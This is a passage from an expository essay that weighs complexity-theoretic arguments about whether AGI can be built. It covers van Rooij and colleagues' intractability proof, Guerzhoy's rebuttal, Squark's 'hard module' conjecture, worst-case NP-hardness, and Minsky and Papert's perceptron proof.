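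They conclude from this that anything engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind, or even like one substantial human ability such as language. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human only because people haven't tested them rigorously enough. They also say that building a mind one ability at a time can't help, because a fast way to build the parts and put them together would be a fast way to build the whole.

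Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the claim for psychologists, writing that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. They rely on the 2024 theorem and don't offer a new proof. They also argue that a system can predict behaviour without explaining it. Radboud University's report on the article gives their example of tide tables, which people used long before they knew what caused the tides. This is a good argument against treating a language model as a theory of the mind, but not against AGI, because a table is enough for a harbour master who only wants to know when a ship can leave.

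### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the task of classifying photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. If the situations are the photographs and the behaviours are their labels, every step of the proof still holds, so it would show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable too. But a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The proof would also show that it is intractable to learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is trivial.

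Something must therefore be wrong, and Guerzhoy traces the error to the proof's assumption about where the examples come from. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with examples from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns from human behaviour may not work on the strange sources in Hirahara's problem, so Dr Ingenia could have a fast method for learning from people that doesn't help with the second step of the reduction.

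The appendix to the 2024 paper requires the learning method to work whatever the source of its examples. The proof holds under that requirement, but it then concerns learning any efficiently computable pattern from examples, rather than human behaviour in particular. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method is likely to do that. For example, no known method can learn a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. Van Rooij and colleagues do not show that human behaviour contains anything similar.

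The 2024 paper's closest thing to a defence is its restriction to sources that can be sampled efficiently. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has also treated this restriction as important in a public post. It excludes some sources that no brain could produce, but it still allows a hash function, which is quick to compute, and countless other sources that have nothing to do with people.

Guerzhoy then says that a better proof would have to define "human-like" precisely, since nobody can prove a theorem about the structure of human behaviour without a mathematical description of that structure. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, a record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess, and photographs of natural scenes have regularities that random dots lack. A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would also have to rule out every inductive bias that might suit it. No learning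 method is best for every possible pattern, but the bias of convolutional networks, for example, suits photographs very well.

One possible repair to the proof is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so their behaviour includes hard patterns. For example, if a clerk encrypts messages by hand with a secret key, no machine could learn to predict her output from the messages alone. Guerzhoy accepts this but doesn't find the failure interesting, because anyone can make learning impossible by withholding the information that matters. The clerk's colleagues have human-level intelligence, and they couldn't predict her output either.

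Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is tractable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, and human behaviour might turn out to be unlearnable for some undiscovered reason. But his objection refutes their claim to have proved AGI intractable. They described their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty because they had made Dr Ingenia's job easier in many ways. However, they also required her method to work on sources unlike any person, which made her job much harder, so the result isn't a lower bound on how hard the job is for real engineers.

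The theorem's low bar also makes it easier to compare with actual systems. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AIs don't meet even this standard. Writing is human behaviour, so we can treat the start of a passage as the situation and its last word as the behaviour. In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3 on a set of passages with the last word missing, and 76% of the time it supplied the word the author had used. Picking at random from 50,000 words would succeed 0.002% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that writing is only one kind of behaviour, and that success on short passages won't scale up to complex situations. But language models generally predict text better when they have more of it, at least up to the lengths they were trained for, and the theorem doesn't give a length at which this should stop.

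The theorem is more relevant to claims that AGI is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right to reject the claim that a learning method is certain to produce AGI because enough data will eventually teach a machine anything. But most engineers don't need that much certainty. Thompson, for example, had no proof that his search would find a circuit that could tell two tones apart.

### Did evolution get lucky with a "hard module"?

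In the mid-2010s, the LessWrong contributor Squark made a more modest claim in the post *Computation complexity of AGI design*. Squark conjectured that an AGI program could run efficiently once found, but that finding it is intractable. Squark supported the conjecture with analogies and called the argument "handwaving" in the comments.

Mathematics seems to rule out some extremely powerful algorithms, which suggests by analogy that AGI may be intractable. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed that no algorithm can decide which mathematical statements have proofs, and most researchers doubt that any fast algorithm solves every problem in NP. An AGI would be similarly powerful, since people could give it all their other problems. Another analogy comes from the type of prediction that AIXI uses, which requires exponential computation when the programs it considers have a time limit.

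Squark then treated AGI design as a search for a program with a high score on some mathematical measure of intelligence. The conjecture is that programs with high scores have high *Levin–Kolmogorov complexity*. To calculate this for a program, consider every shorter or longer program that could produce it, and find the one with the smallest value of

length in bits + log₂(running time in steps)

Suppose the best way to produce an AGI is a 1,000-bit program that runs for about a trillion (2^40) steps. The AGI's complexity is then 1,040. A blind search for that program might take on the order of 2^1,040 steps, which is hopeless.

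If that is right, evolution shouldn't have managed it either. Squark's answer was that evolution had been extraordinarily lucky, and that we see its success only because of an observation selection effect. But if intelligence needed one enormous stroke of luck between chimpanzees and people, it seems odd that so much else about the human brain also changed in that short period. Squark proposed that intelligence has two parts:

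- The *easy* module is simple enough for ordinary natural selection to improve.
- The *hard* module contains most of the complexity, and no practical search could find it.

In this account, our ancestors had an early version of the easy module attached to a crude substitute for the hard one, which worked only in a narrow range of situations. Then the real hard module appeared by luck, and natural selection quickly improved the easy module around it, turning a chimp-like animal into a human.

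If this is true, nobody will design an AGI from scratch. Engineers will have to copy the hard module from the brain and write a better easy module to go with it. The result could be smarter than a person, but only as far as improving the easy module allows, because finding a better hard module would also be intractable. This is an unusual argument for brain science. Allen and Greaves thought engineers needed to understand the brain because it was so complicated, whereas Squark thought they needed to copy it because evolution had found the hard module through luck that they couldn't expect to repeat.

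One commenter pointed out that people fail at most hard problems, so general limits on algorithms that solve everything don't apply to a machine that is only as good as we are. Another said that builders want any program that works, not the best or shortest one, and that simple rules of thumb often do well on NP-hard problems. Squark agreed that human-level AGI might be feasible even if the difficulty of the general problem grows exponentially. Another participant correctly noted that for some NP-hard problems, even getting close to the best answer seems to be hard. However, nobody has shown that designing an intelligent program is one of them.

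A commenter also objected that a random string of digits is as complex as a string can be, yet anyone can produce one by tossing coins. Squark replied that the post used Levin's version of complexity, which includes running time. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a random string is complex in Levin's version too. Coin tosses easily produce some complex string, but they are very unlikely to produce a particular one. The difficulty of finding an AGI by blind search therefore depends on how many programs would work, which high complexity doesn't determine. If only one 1,000-bit program were an AGI, the search would take about 10^301 attempts, but if one in a million were, it would take about a million.

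An even bigger gap in the argument is that a complex program isn't necessarily difficult to create. An encyclopedia is extremely complex in this sense, because no short program could write it from nothing, but a photocopier can reproduce it in an hour. Levin's measure describes how hard it is to produce a program with no input, whereas machine learning uses a vast amount of input. When a company trains a language model, most of the model's complexity comes from the training text, so high complexity doesn't mean that the company had to find the model by search.

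Squark could reply that this text came from human brains, so a language model would be a way of copying the hard module from people's writing without examining their neurons. That may be partly true, and it would preserve the idea that evolution was lucky. But it would also remove the reason to reverse engineer the brain, since people would already have written down much of what matters. A machine that developed general intelligence without any human examples would be strong evidence against the conjecture in either form.

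If the conjecture's hard module appeared after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, engineers should find it easier to match chimpanzees' abilities than uniquely human ones. A commenter pointed out that the opposite had happened: computers were already better than people at chess and at planning deliveries, but couldn't move through a jungle or cooperate in a group as wolves do. Squark answered that computers succeeded only at narrow tasks and failed at creative ones, such as proving theorems or developing theories of physics.

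AI systems have since solved research-level mathematics problems, while robots still can't handle housework. So the first of Squark's two examples of creative work no longer supports the conjecture, and the order of progress still looks different from what we would expect if there were a hard step between chimpanzees and people. Squark was more confident that a hard step existed than about where it was, and placed it beyond the AI of the time. One can keep placing it beyond the latest systems, but each move leaves fewer abilities for the hard module to explain.

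Commenters also mentioned the intelligence of octopuses and birds, and Shulman and Bostrom's paper. After reading the paper, Squark called the post's treatment of observation selection effects "unforgivably" naive, but still expected a better analysis to favour copying the brain.

### What worst-case hardness can say about one problem

An NP-hardness result is about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is usually conjectured, no fast method solves *every* instance of an NP-hard problem, but many instances may be easy. For example, a logic puzzle might ask for a guest list that satisfies conditions such as "Ann comes or Bob stays at home". If every condition mentions at most two people, a computer can always quickly find such a list or show that there isn't one. If conditions can mention three people, the problem is NP-hard. A particular puzzle of this more general kind may still be easy, since its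 conditions might all mention at most two people.

Even instances that look hard are often manageable. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With only 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. Yet *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer Gwern, reports that researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, which is close enough for practical uses such as planning deliveries.

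Neural networks provide an example closer to AGI. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) describes a result that Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published in 1992. The result concerns a network with three artificial neurons, two that read the input and one that combines their answers, where each neuron outputs only yes or no. It is NP-complete to decide whether any weights would make this network classify a given set of examples correctly. Companies now train networks with hundreds of billions of weights, though someone who took the result as a forecast would have expected training to fail for all but the smallest networks.

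They can do this partly because they are solving a different problem from Blum and Rivest's. They don't need the network to get every example right, they can choose a larger network when a small one is hard to train, and they use neurons with gradual outputs, so that training can improve the weights a little at a time. Their data also comes from the world rather than from an adversary. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar conclude from the theorem that the existence of good weights doesn't guarantee that anyone can find them. This leaves open whether training will succeed for any particular network.

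Some people also apply complexity theory to self-improvement. Gwern recounts Naam's argument that designing a mind may get harder with the square of its intelligence. An AI with an intelligence of 2, twice that of the team that built it, could then design a mind with an intelligence of only √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of its own. The arithmetic is right for one AI with a fixed amount of time and hardware. But if four copies of the AI can do four times as much work, they can design a mind with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.8, which is 40% more than their own. Naam's assumption implies that each improvement takes more work, but it doesn't show that the work can't be done.

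Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that such limits would apply to human brains as much as to machines. To match or surpass people, a machine only needs rules of thumb as good as theirs or better, and doesn't have to solve every NP-hard problem quickly.

Mathematicians *can* sometimes prove that a method will fail at one particular task, but they do so by using the details of the task. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published such a proof about the perceptron, Rosenblatt's early neural network. Consider a single artificial neuron that reads two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It should answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. It multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a constant b, and answers yes if the total is above zero. For the four possible inputs to come out right, we need:

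- b < 0, so that it answers no when both inputs are 0
- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, so that it answers yes when only one input is 1
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, so that it answers no when both inputs are 1

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is even larger, so it is also above zero, which contradicts the last condition. No weights will work, however long anyone trains the neuron. This proves that one kind of machine cannot do one specific task, though a network with a second layer of neurons does it easily. A similar proof about AGI would need an equally exact description of what people can do, and would have to cover every kind of machine.

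Even without a proof, it can still be reasonable to believe that a particular problem is out of reach. For example, banks and websites use encryption keys that rely on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the two primes that produced it. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number, using about 2,700 years of processor time. The usual keys have 617 digits, and nobody is known to have broken a properly made one. People trust these keys because experts have spent decades looking for a fast method, and because the work required grows in a way they can measure. This trust isn't based on NP-hardness, since nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard.

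Searching for AGI is very different from searching for a secret key, so years of failure at AGI are not the same kind of evidence. A wrong key opens nothing, even if it is almost right, so a codebreaker can't start with a poor key and gradually improve it. AI researchers can usually tell when one system is slightly better than another, and they have made most of their progress by keeping small improvements. AGI would be out of reach in the same way as a good key only if it required some part that is useless until it is almost exactly right. Squark's hard module would be such a part, but nobody has identified an ability that depends on one.
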